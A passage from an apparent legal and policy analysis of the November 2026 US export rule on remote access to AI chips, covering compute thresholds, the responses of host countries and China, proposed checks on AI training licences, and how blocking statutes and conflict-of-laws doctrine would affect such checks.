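BIS also adds up chips across data centers that are linked, meaning they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If the Johor operator gave its Chinese customer access to 400 H100s there and another 400 at a linked site in Indonesia, the total would pass the threshold, though neither site would alone. Large cloud firms link many of their sites, and Morrison Foerster suggests that they consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese and other covered customers from the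 rest. It also suggests that companies comment on how BIS adds up chips across sites.

The most important clause for existing data centers covers changes of use. Suppose the Johor operator bought its chips for Malaysian banks and a year later rents them to the Chinese developer. The chips have not moved, but BIS treats the change as a new in-country transfer, so the operator itself must get an export licence. This applies even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Treating a new use as a transfer could also bring a new, unlicensed AI training run on old chips under US law.

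The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS considers them less of a threat. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could therefore rent thousands of chips to rank videos, but the operator would need BIS's permission to supply the same chips for training a chatbot.

An operator may find it hard to tell the two uses apart. Both can involve training a large neural network on the same accelerators, and some newer recommender systems use designs taken from language models. The operator can see how many chips ByteDance has booked, but may need access to the code or a statement from ByteDance to know what the chips are for.

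### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations, which comes to 15,832 for an Nvidia H100. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so an operator crosses it with the 758th H100. The table shows the same calculation for other chips, using their approximate rated speeds.

| Chip | Calculation of TPP | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
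|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 624 × 8 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI300X (2023) | 2,615 × 8 | 20,920 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

These are small numbers for a commercial data center. Nvidia sells B200-generation chips in racks of 72, so five full racks would be enough to reach the threshold. The number of chips needed will keep falling as chips get faster, unless BIS raises the threshold.

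The threshold is also low compared with the largest training runs. Developers often train models with 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the 8-bit speed shown in the table. At 40% of that 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 2.3 × 10^24 in 90 days. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. Doing so in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s, 42 times as many.

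BIS measures the computing power available at one time, however long the customer uses it. A Chinese company could use 700 H100s for a year, performing about 9 × 10^24 operations, and stay below the threshold, but it would exceed the threshold if it used 800 for one day and performed only about 3 × 10^22. Counting total operations would be a better way to catch large training runs. BIS's measure is easier to apply at the start, though, because an operator knows how many chips a customer has booked but may not know how often the customer will renew.

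A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Each operator would be below the threshold and might not know about the others. If the customer joined the sites to train one model, BIS might count them as linked, but it would first have to discover the arrangement.

### The five countries and the American exemption

Section 744.24 applies worldwide and depends on the data center's customers. Under a separate requirement, companies now need an export licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries, whoever the final customers are. BIS thinks chips in these countries are more likely than normal to end up somewhere they should not. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

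Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transactions. Stan says the supplier must do this monthly. Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary can therefore receive new accelerators without an export licence. A Malaysian, Japanese or French operator in the same industrial park needs a licence, even if it serves only local hospitals.

The exemption applies only to the five-country requirement. Microsoft would still need an export licence under section 744.24 to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese developer.

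There is a reasonable security argument for this distinction. The United States can demand records from an American parent and fine it at home, but has much less power over a Malaysian company with no American assets. However, the exemption gives American cloud firms a commercial advantage in five growing markets. Host governments will find it harder to believe that the rule is only about security when their own companies have to wait for permission and American competitors do not.

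BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may restrict imports from them, require more export licences or lower their standing in the US export-control system. It could put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. These threats give host countries a reason to enforce the rule, even though they never agreed to it. Import restrictions would be especially broad because they could hurt industries unrelated to AI, such as furniture or clothing.

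### How host states, China and investors responded

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). But he said it would help American officials check how companies there were using chips, and would act against businesses that used Singapore to evade the controls. The same day, the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access to American technology.

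Singapore had already let BIS inspect goods and documents at Megaspeed in June 2025. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-center company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Singapore's police and customs had begun investigating several companies four months before the inspection. BIS cannot make such a visit on its own authority, so the host government's cooperation matters as much as the wording of the rule.

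Being accommodating would also do Singapore little harm. It accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported sales in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Most went straight to other countries. Wong expected Singapore to lose some of this trade but was more concerned about chips for companies and data centers in Singapore.

Malaysia has more to lose. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of data-center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects relying on Chinese demand for AI were now at risk. Lenders had become nervous before the rule appeared. On 13 November, bankers told Teoh (2026) that about half of the financing deals for planned data centers in the country had stopped (*Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

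Share prices fell too. Shares in MN Holdings, an engineering company that works on power connections for data centers, fell as much as 19% during the day on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The rule placed no duty on the lenders or shareholders, but they reacted because a data center that cannot get chips, or loses its largest customer, may not repay its loans.

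AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's government at first told companies to comply with the rule, in advice given by the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, on 18 November. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government also asked the United States to clarify the rule and planned to notify 117 approved data-center projects of the official US requirements once it had them.

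By 1 December, the government had become less accommodating. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His position would leave out most of the companies that the five-country requirement is meant to control, since American firms are already exempt. Although Malaysia decides which investors to admit, it cannot make American companies sell them accelerators.

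The Malaysian response most useful for AI licensing came before the rule. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Johari said on 12 November that the government was considering a law to monitor data centers, including how they use high-performance chips. Malaysia's existing permit covers only chips that leave or pass through the country. The proposed law could give Malaysian officials the information they would need to check AI licences, though they might also be pressed to share it with BIS.

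China warned of retaliation. It could punish American companies, and could also forbid firms that do business in China from obeying the rule. An operator that refused a Chinese customer might then lose other Chinese business.

Parts of the industry may seek changes during the comment period. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the treatment of linked data centers, directly or through trade associations. Large cloud firms have the most reason to comment, because they may have to add up Chinese demand across many sites.

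### Whether BIS can reach earlier deployments

A data center that already served Chinese customers above the threshold has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get an export licence. If it continues the service without a licence, it will "face future export restrictions". The rule separately allows 30 days for some chips that were already on their way to a buyer.

If an operator ignored the deadline, BIS would have a stronger case for refusing it new chips than for fining it. The operator could argue that it has kept the same chips for the same customer and purpose, so BIS has no transfer to license. Threatening future restrictions instead of imposing an immediate penalty would let BIS avoid much of that argument.

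The legality of past services is also in dispute. Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's assertions about earlier deployments as "significant but contestable". BIS might argue that an operator that bought chips solely for a Chinese tenant was really acquiring them for that tenant, and so needed an export licence under the 2023 requirement. BIS also warned in May 2025 that an export licence could be necessary if a cloud provider knew that a Chinese customer would use the chips to train AI for weapons or military intelligence.

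Operators can reply that BIS had twice advised that supplying computing power was not an export. They could also cite *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency generally cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress expressly gave it that power. An operator with an ordinary commercial tenant and no sign of military use would have the stronger case. It might still struggle to challenge the rule, because the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review. The operator could at least raise these arguments in its defence if BIS tried to fine it.

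The answer also matters to other companies, because the EAR forbid anyone to finance, service, buy or use a controlled item if they know of a violation connected with it. If the original deployment was illegal, a bank that refinanced the data center or an engineer who repaired its servers could also be at risk. This uncertainty could deter lenders even if BIS never brought a case.

### What would have to change for an AI licence

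The rule already contains many parts of a licence-check duty. Operators must identify their customers, measure how much computing power those customers use and get permission for use above a threshold. BIS had begun asking for some of this information under its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register. Applicants under that policy must list remote users with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Russia and six other places.

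But BIS screens customers by nationality, which is a poor guide to the danger of what they train. A British developer could rent 100,000 accelerators in France for the largest training run in history without needing permission under section 744.24, while a Chinese-owned company could need permission to train a small weather model on 800 H100s. American developers produce most of the world's strongest models, and the rule does not restrict their training.

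This is defensible if the aim is to slow China's military and intelligence services, which is BIS's justification for the rule. An AI licence would have a different purpose. The operator would ask every customer, including its own parent company, for a licence for any run above a set number of operations. The customer's nationality might help the operator decide where to verify the licence, but it would not affect who needed one.

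BIS could fairly easily rewrite the text of section 744.24 to enforce an AI licence. The rule would cover customers without a valid licence instead of customers from Macau and D:5 countries, and it would count total operations instead of chip speed. BIS would also have to trust licences from other governments, including China if it joined the agreement. At present, BIS and other US agencies decide whether to grant permission, and neither the host state nor the customer's government has a vote.

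The penalty would need more work, because it threatens some operators less than others. BIS can make an operator's future chip supplies depend on compliance, which is a serious threat to a cloud firm that plans to keep growing but less so to an operator that already has enough chips for one large training run. At $2 per chip-hour, renting out 32,000 H100s for 90 days would bring in about $138 million. A firm such as Microsoft would be foolish to risk its supply of accelerators for that sum, but the operator of a struggling data center with no money for new chips might accept it. BIS could cut off the operator's supplies afterwards, but the customer would already have the trained model.

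## Blocking statutes: laws that forbid obeying foreign laws

A host state that objects to a foreign licence check can pass a blocking statute, which makes it illegal to comply with the check. A data-center manager who turned away an unlicensed customer would then risk a penalty in the host state.

Britain passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act in 1980, largely because British companies faced antitrust claims for triple damages in American courts. The EU adopted its blocking statute, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96*, in 1996, after the United States extended its sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya to foreign companies. China issued its first blocking rules in 2021 and a much broader decree in April 2026.

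| | United Kingdom (1980) | European Union (1996) | China (2021 and 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign laws covered | Those a minister names in an order | Those listed in an annex | Those officials identify case by case |
| Who must not obey | Anyone doing business in the UK whom the minister directs | EU companies, EU residents and anyone working in the EU | Chinese citizens and companies under the 2021 rules; any organisation or individual under the 2026 decree |
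| Exemptions | The minister can attach exceptions | The European Commission can let a firm comply if refusing would seriously damage it or the EU | Chinese citizens and organisations can apply |
| Penalties | A fine, with no upper limit in serious cases | Each member state decides; up to €500,000 in Germany | Warnings and fines; under the decree, also limits on trade, public contracts, data transfers and travel |
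| Recovery of losses | The punitive part of a foreign award of multiple damages | Any loss, including legal costs, from whoever caused it | Losses, from whoever obeyed the foreign law |

### Britain's ministerial orders

The British act gives a minister wide discretion to act against foreign measures that regulate international trade. He can make an order against a measure if it applies to British business outside the foreign country and threatens Britain's trading interests, even if it is not yet in force. He can then direct firms not to comply. The act counts any business activity as trade, so renting out AI chips would qualify. A separate power lets him forbid firms to give foreign authorities commercial documents that are outside the foreign country, which could cover the records from a licence check.

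Britain used the act in the 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline, when it directed four companies to ignore the American restrictions. One of them, John Brown Engineering, shipped its turbines from Scotland, and the United States then cut off the company's supply of American oil and gas equipment. In 1992, Britain made another order against parts of the US embargo on Cuba. Since leaving the EU, Britain has kept its own version of the EU regulation.

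### The EU's list of foreign laws

The EU statute covers only the foreign laws in its annex, all of which are American and concern Cuba or Iran. They include the two sanctions programmes that bind American-owned companies abroad, so the EU has already objected to one method a headquarters state might use to enforce an AI licence. But the annex does not include the Export Administration Regulations, so a French cloud operator can obey the US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips without breaking the EU statute.

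The Commission can add a law to the annex by delegated act, and Parliament and the Council then have two months to object. It used this power after President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was withdrawing from the nuclear deal with Iran. The Commission adopted the change on 6 June, and the new annex took effect on 7 August, the day the first American sanctions returned. It could add an American law on AI licences about as quickly.

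Once a law is on the list, EU companies must not comply with it, "whether directly or through a subsidiary or other intermediary person". This ban binds the German subsidiary of an American cloud firm but not the parent in Seattle. An American engineer posted to Frankfurt would also be barred from blocking a computing job to comply with a listed law, but a colleague in Seattle would not. The German subsidiary could still violate the ban if it arranged for the colleague to block the job.

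The subsidiary could ask the Commission for permission to comply. Several of the Commission's criteria would help its case, including whether the firm has a parent in the country that made the law, whether it would lose essential supplies that it could not reasonably replace, and whether there is a threat to safety or human life. An American-owned operator could point to its parent, its need for new Nvidia chips and the danger of an unlicensed model. The Commission could still refuse, particularly if it thought the American licensing system was designed to protect American developers.

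The Commission has granted at least one such permission. In 2020, it let Clearstream, a German company that holds securities for investors, comply with US sanctions against IFIC, an Iranian-owned investor in Germany. IFIC had no say in the decision, and the EU's General Court rejected its challenge in 2023. The Commission could likewise permit a cloud provider to refuse service to an AI developer without giving the developer a chance to object.

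### Bank Melli and the telephone lines

The main judgment on the EU statute concerns a customer that lost its telephone and internet service. Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank with a branch in Germany, bought these services from Telekom Deutschland. It always paid on time and could not do business in Germany without them. Telekom Deutschland is part of the Deutsche Telekom group, which earned about half its revenue in the United States.

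On 5 November 2018, the United States restored sanctions on foreigners who dealt with listed Iranian companies, including Bank Melli. Eleven days later, Telekom cancelled all the bank's contracts with immediate effect. It did the same to at least four other companies with links to Iran. On 28 November, a Hamburg court ordered Telekom to continue the service until the contracts' normal notice periods ended. Telekom then gave ordinary notice without stating a reason, and the bank argued that Telekom was doing so to obey the United States.

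In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union first decided that the statute applies even if no American official has given the company an order. The threat of a penalty alone can change what a company does, so a ban that depended on a specific order would miss much of the compliance it is meant to prevent.

The second issue was the burden of proof. A company may end a contract with a sanctioned customer without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was obeying a listed American law, the company must prove that it was not. German law would otherwise have left the burden on Bank Melli, which had no access to Telekom's internal discussions. *Opinion of Advocate General Hogan* (Hogan, 2021), written to advise the court, had gone further and proposed that Telekom justify the cancellation from the start.

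Finally, the judges said a court could cancel the termination and make Telekom keep serving the bank, unless the effects on Telekom would be disproportionate. The Hamburg court had to weigh the statute's aims against how much money Telekom might lose in the United States and how likely that loss was. The court could also hold it against Telekom that the company had never asked the Commission for permission. The fine also had to be proportionate and take account of any order to restore the contracts.

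Cloud operators would find it harder than Telekom to hide their reasons. If software rejects a booking because the customer has not entered a licence number, the operator's records show why. An operator might say the check was its own safety policy, but a court would be sceptical if the policy had appeared in the same week as a foreign law.

The proportionality test would help the operator more. Losing access to new accelerators could threaten a cloud firm's whole business, and a judge might hesitate to impose that risk for one customer. The result would depend partly on timing, because a customer with no contract yet would have much less to enforce. A customer in the middle of a training run could ask for an urgent order to keep its chips, and the first Hamburg order took only 12 days.

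### China's 2021 rules and Decree 835

China's first blocking law, the Ministry of Commerce's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021), covers foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with companies in third countries. American sanctions that punish a Chinese refinery for buying Iranian oil are an example. A Chinese company that faces such a restriction must report it within 30 days. If officials decide the foreign law is unjustified, the ministry can issue a prohibition order against recognising, enforcing or obeying it.

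A company can apply for an exemption, and the ministry should decide within 30 days. If someone without an exemption obeys the foreign law, any Chinese company harmed as a result can sue. It can also sue a person who benefited from a foreign judgment based on the blocked law. The government may offer support to companies that suffer large losses from following the order.

The ministry issued no orders under these rules for more than five years. Then, on 13 April 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, published Decree 835. In Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), Article 6 requires officials to consider whether the foreign measure violates international law and the basic norms of international relations, and whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign state. They must also consider the harm to China's sovereignty,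 security and development interests or to Chinese citizens and organisations, and any "other factors that should be considered".

The second factor would matter most for an AI licence. An American law that stopped a Chinese developer from using a data center in Malaysia would have a stronger connection with the United States if American staff assigned the chips than if the only link was that the chips were designed there. China could not easily object to every such foreign law, because in Article 4 of the decree it claims jurisdiction over foreign conduct that has an appropriate connection with China. The article suggests treaties or talks when two states claim authority over the same conduct.

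Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) notes that Decree 835 can apply to foreign measures on antitrust, anti-corruption and data protection, not only to those on trade with third countries. Debevoise also thinks the ban on carrying out an improper measure is meant to bind foreigners as well as Chinese companies, although only Chinese citizens and organisations can ask for permission to comply. An American cloud firm's Chinese subsidiary could therefore ask for permission, but its Malaysian subsidiary apparently could not.

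The decree created a Malicious Entity List for foreign organisations and individuals that promote an improper measure or help carry it out. According to the law firm Reed Smith, China can freeze a listed company's assets, bar its staff from the country and forbid Chinese companies to trade or share data with it. The government can also punish companies that a listed organisation controls.

Officials also have gentler options under Article 13. They can call a company in for a talk, tell it to correct its behaviour or issue a prohibition order. Unlike a prohibition order under the 2021 rules, which targets a foreign law, one under Decree 835 requires a particular company or person to stop carrying out a foreign measure. Violating the order can lead to fines, restrictions on trade and data transfers, and exclusion from public contracts. Article 14 lets Chinese citizens and organisations sue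 anyone who harms them by carrying out an improper measure.

Lawyers disagree about how dangerous this is for ordinary companies. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), by two lawyers at China's Global Law Office, emphasises the warnings that come before a penalty. They think a company faces administrative penalties only if it disobeys a prohibition order, though its customers may sue earlier. They also think the Malicious Entity List is generally for politicians, think tanks and advisers, not commercial firms. Debevoise finds the wording broad enough to include companies that carry out foreign measures.

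The broader reading seems safer for a cloud firm to plan around. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) reports that China put an American compliance-testing company on a separate countermeasure list in August 2026. A firm whose software blocked Chinese developers would be an even more obvious target.

### The first orders

China issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026. Since March 2025, the United States had imposed sanctions on five Chinese refineries, including Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian, for allegedly buying Iranian oil. The Ministry of Commerce used the 2021 rules to tell Chinese citizens and companies not to recognise, enforce or comply with the sanctions on these refineries. The order does not cover other American sanctions on Iran.

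This put banks and insurers in China in a difficult position. Refusing to deal with a refinery could bring a penalty in China, while dealing with it could break US sanctions (Morrison Foerster, *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026*, 2026). In an article published by Conventus Law (2026), the Chinese law firm JunHe warns multinational companies not to assume that the order lets them ignore their home country's law. It recommends looking for exemptions on both sides and giving automatic refusals a separate legal review in China. A cloud firm with a single worldwide licence check would have to do something similar.

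China first used Decree 835 two weeks later, during a European Commission investigation into whether Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, had received unfair subsidies. The Commission had reportedly asked Chinese banks for extensive records, and the Chinese authorities forbade anyone in China to help the investigation. China was thus willing to intervene over a request for records, before anyone had penalised Nuctech. It could similarly block the reporting part of a licence check before any operator refused a customer.

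China used the decree again on 19 August, against an EU investigation of JD.com, an online retailer that was trying to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy for about $2.5 billion. China Economic Review's *China orders entities not to assist EU’s JD.com probe* (2026) describes this as the second use of the regulations. China again objected to demands for information in China.

Private lawsuits under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 had started before Decree 835. Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, had tried to send about $40 million to a Hong Kong company through two American banks, which froze or surrendered the money because of US sanctions. In February and March 2026, Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai, and the courts agreed to hear the cases. If Haiyue wins, a Chinese AI developer could try suing an American cloud firm's subsidiary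 in Shanghai if the firm refused to serve it in Malaysia.

China has been more cautious about US chip controls. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export law, and China's Ministry of Commerce replied that anyone carrying out the US measures might be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. After the November 2026 rule on remote access, the ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry had apparently not issued a blocking order against the rule by early December.

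The 2021 rules would fit the new chip rule well, because that rule restricts Chinese companies' business with data centers in third countries. But an order under the 2021 rules could hurt the Chinese companies it was meant to help. A Malaysian operator with no assets in China could ignore the order, while one with assets there might stop accepting Chinese customers to avoid being sued if it later refused to serve them.

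### A licence check required by one state

Suppose the United States, acting alone, passes a law that makes American cloud firms check AI licences at all their subsidiaries' data centers. An unlicensed developer in Munich asks one firm's German subsidiary for 32,000 chips, and the subsidiary refuses.

At first the EU statute would not apply, because the new law would not be in its annex. The developer could sue only under ordinary contract or competition law. If the Commission added the law, the subsidiary would need permission to refuse the developer. Germany's maximum fine of €500,000 would be less than half a percent of the roughly $138 million the chips could earn in 90 days. A claim by the developer for its losses could cost the subsidiary far more than the fine.

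In Britain, the minister would decide whether to forbid the subsidiary to comply, and could limit the ban to certain customers. A government that shared the American concern about large training runs could allow the check but block demands for British customers' records.

A Chinese developer that lost access to a Malaysian data center could report this under the 2021 rules and ask for a prohibition order. If a cloud firm refused service inside China, Decree 835 would be the more natural basis. Either way, China would have the most power over cloud firms with staff, assets or customers in China, and little over an American company that had already left the Chinese market.

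Each of these governments could also choose not to act. A headquarters state could make a blocking order less likely by applying the same licence rules to its own developers and accepting licences issued by other governments. Doing so would make it harder to present the check as a way to hold back foreign competitors.

### The same check under a treaty

If the blocking state joined an international agreement on AI licences, it would have little reason to punish operators for following that agreement. The EU would leave the American law out of its annex, or remove it if it was already listed. The EU could still object if the United States required more than the agreement did, for instance by refusing runs of 10^25 operations when the agreed threshold was 10^26. The annex describes what each foreign law requires, so the Commission could list only the extra American requirement.

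Article 15 of China's 2021 rules exempts the extraterritorial use of foreign laws "as provided for in treaties or international agreements to which China is a party". A treaty that required each member to license training runs on its own territory might not be enough, because it would not provide for American checks in Malaysia. The drafters should therefore state expressly that a headquarters state may require checks by its firms' foreign subsidiaries.

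Decree 835 is less direct. The first factor in Article 6 is whether a measure violates international law, and a measure that China had accepted by treaty would be hard to describe that way. In Britain, the minister could still legally block the measure, because a treaty does not by itself change British statutes. But using that power against a check the treaty required would put Britain in breach of the treaty.

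A treaty helps much less if the blocking state has not joined it. China's exception for treaties covers only those it has joined, so China could treat checks by 30 treaty members in much the same way as a check by the United States alone. The political argument would differ, though. China's stated complaint about the refinery sanctions was that they were unilateral and lacked United Nations authorisation. The first objection would be less persuasive against a widely supported treaty, but the second would still apply unless the Security Council, where China has a veto, endorsed the treaty.

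If the EU stayed out, it could add the members' licensing laws to the annex of its blocking statute one by one. The legal work would be manageable, because few countries have large cloud firms. Getting chips would be harder. If the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands had all joined, European operators that obeyed the statute might be unable to buy advanced chips.

### Whether companies obey blocking statutes

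There seem to be no reliable figures on how often companies obey blocking statutes. A company that follows American sanctions has an incentive to say it acted for commercial reasons. Well-known cases suggest that the American penalty often matters more to companies than the penalty for breaking a blocking statute.

Many large European companies still left Iran after the EU updated its blocking statute in 2018. The French oil company Total gave up a gas project worth nearly $5 billion. It had said before the update that it would leave unless the United States gave it a waiver, because American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks, cut off several Iranian banks that November. It said it was protecting the stability of the global financial system and did not cite US sanctions.

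EU imports from Iran fell from about €9.5 billion in 2018 to less than €1 billion in 2019. The statute never required anyone to trade with Iran, so a company could lawfully stop buying Iranian oil because it thought the oil was a bad investment. But the statute was supposed to counteract the effects of the sanctions, and it failed to preserve most of the trade.

Some companies have reversed steps they took to comply with the US embargo on Cuba. In 1997, Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary removed Cuban-made pyjamas from its shelves because of the embargo. Canada's blocking law forbade this, and after a public outcry the subsidiary put the pyjamas back on sale. In 2007, the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans while an American investment fund was buying it. Austria began proceedings under the EU statute, but dropped the case after BAWAG got American permission to serve the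 customers and reopened the accounts.

Both disputes involved little money, and the American government had no urgent reason to prevent the transactions. A large cloud firm would be closer to Total's position, because it would need American chips, software and customers much more than it needed one unlicensed developer. The Chinese laws may have more effect than the EU statute because they can threaten a firm's access to a very large market, but it is too early to tell whether the May 2026 order has changed what banks do.

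### Blocking statutes as bargaining tools

Supporters of these laws reply that changing companies' behaviour is only part of the purpose. A blocking statute also shows the other government that its policy will cause trouble for its own companies and gives it a reason to negotiate. On this view, a statute could succeed even if no government ever fined anyone under it.

The EU's first dispute over its statute supports this. In 1996, the US Helms-Burton Act allowed Americans to sue foreign companies that used property confiscated by Cuba. The EU passed its blocking statute and brought a case at the World Trade Organization. It suspended the case in 1997, and the two sides reached a wider understanding in 1998. American presidents kept the lawsuits on hold until May 2019. The blocking statute may have helped, but the trade case was probably at least as important.

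The same approach failed over Iran in 2018. The United States refused the broad exemptions that Britain, France and Germany had requested, and restored its sanctions on schedule. President Trump had made leaving the nuclear deal a central promise and was willing to annoy his allies to fulfil it.

China's record is also mixed. Morrison Foerster cites press reports that Trump considered lifting the sanctions on the five refineries after he visited China in May 2026. That is encouraging for China, but the two governments were also negotiating about many other things. China made its threat over the November chip rule days before another meeting between Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Holding back a blocking order may have been useful because China could still offer not to issue one.

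A state enforcing an AI licence would have less room to compromise than the United States had over Cuban bank accounts. It could not safely exempt a developer to satisfy the host state, because one exempted training run might produce the model the enforcing state feared. But it could let the host's own officials carry out the licence check and issue any refusals, and ask only for proof that the check had taken place.

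## What courts and firms do when two states give opposite orders

Many disputes over a licence check would be easier to settle because the firm could obey both governments. Suppose state A, where the firm has its headquarters, requires a licence for any AI training run above 10^25 operations, while state B, where the data center stands, sets its threshold at 10^26. If the data center refuses an unlicensed run of 5 × 10^25 operations, it obeys A without breaking B's law, which allows the run but does not require anyone to carry it out.

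American lawyers speak of a "true conflict" only when obeying one state means breaking the other's law. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), after American states accused London reinsurers of agreeing to restrict the insurance available in the United States. The reinsurers argued that British law allowed the agreement, but the court found no conflict because British law did not require it. Four justices disagreed, partly because Britain had its own system for regulating reinsurance. A host state that had deliberately left training runs unlicensed could raise the same objection.

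B would create a true conflict if it forbade the data center from checking for A's licence, refusing the customer or reporting to A. Few governments are likely to forbid a company from asking its customer for a document. A ban on refusing service is more plausible, since a blocking statute can have that effect. China already bans firms from reporting data that foreign authorities want, but under such a ban the firm could still check the licence and turn the customer away, and A could settle for less information.

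A contract can also produce a true conflict when B has no law on the subject. The Dutch court that ordered Sensor to deliver its geophones in 1982 was enforcing an ordinary sales contract. A cloud firm can prevent this by reserving the right in every new contract to refuse unlicensed runs, but the clause would not help with contracts it has already signed.

### Evidence held abroad

The leading American case on foreign evidence is the Supreme Court's *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. United States District Court* (1987). In 1980, an aircraft crashed in Iowa and injured the pilot and a passenger. They and a third person sued its makers, two companies owned by the French state, and asked for documents held in France. The makers replied that a French law made it a crime to hand over such evidence for a foreign lawsuit, and that the plaintiffs should use the procedure in the Hague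 Evidence Convention, a treaty that both France and the United States had joined.

The court decided that the treaty was optional and that the French law did not take away an American judge's power to order the evidence. It said judges should weigh the two countries' interests in each case, as a matter of comity. It listed five factors: how important the documents are, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether there is another way to get it, and how badly each country's interests would suffer. Four justices would have made the treaty the normal first step. They feared that American judges would weigh these interests badly and seldom use the treaty.

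If A's courts used this test, its regulator would have a good chance of getting the usage records of one suspicious training run, because the request would be narrow and the records might be the only proof of the run's size. The regulator would have a weaker case for demanding every customer's logs, especially if B's officials had offered to inspect the records themselves.

American judges have often ordered companies to produce evidence despite foreign secrecy laws. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had withheld records in an investigation into North Korean finance. The banks said Chinese law required the United States to request the records through the two countries' legal assistance agreement. The judges accepted that the laws conflicted but noted that such requests to China had rarely produced bank records. English courts take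 a similar approach. In the same year, the Court of Appeal ordered Iran's Bank Mellat to disclose customer documents although Iranian law prohibited it.

Judges consider whether the foreign government punishes anyone. In *Aérospatiale*, the magistrate noted that France did not seem to have enforced its law strictly. France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine against a lawyer in 2007, but one modest fine does little to persuade an American judge that a company faces a serious risk of punishment.

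### When a foreign government ordered the conduct

A firm on trial has a stronger defence if a foreign government ordered the conduct at issue. In American antitrust law, this defence is known as foreign sovereign compulsion. An American refiner accused oil companies of boycotting it, but in 1970 a federal court in Delaware ruled for the companies because Venezuela had forbidden them to supply the refiner.

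The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission set out their view of the defence in 2017 guidelines. The foreign state must have compelled the conduct, not just permitted or encouraged it, and the penalty for disobedience must be severe. The firm must normally be able to carry out the order entirely within that state's territory. The order must also come from the state acting as a government, which would exclude a demand from a state-owned customer. The current Restatement adds that the firm must have tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. A cloud firm that had lobbied B to forbid licence checks would struggle to meet that condition.

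Comity gives the court another way to dismiss a case, as a dispute over vitamin C showed. In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese manufacturers for fixing export prices. China's Ministry of Commerce told the court that Chinese law had required the companies to coordinate prices. The buyers pointed out that China had told the World Trade Organization it stopped managing vitamin C exports in 2002. A jury found for the buyers in 2013, but an appeals court reversed the judgment in 2016, saying it had to accept the ministry's reasonable account of Chinese law.

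The Supreme Court disagreed in 2018, holding unanimously that a judge should give a foreign government's account of its own law respectful consideration but does not have to accept it. The judge should look at how clear and well supported the account is, why the government gave it, and whether it fits what the government has said before.

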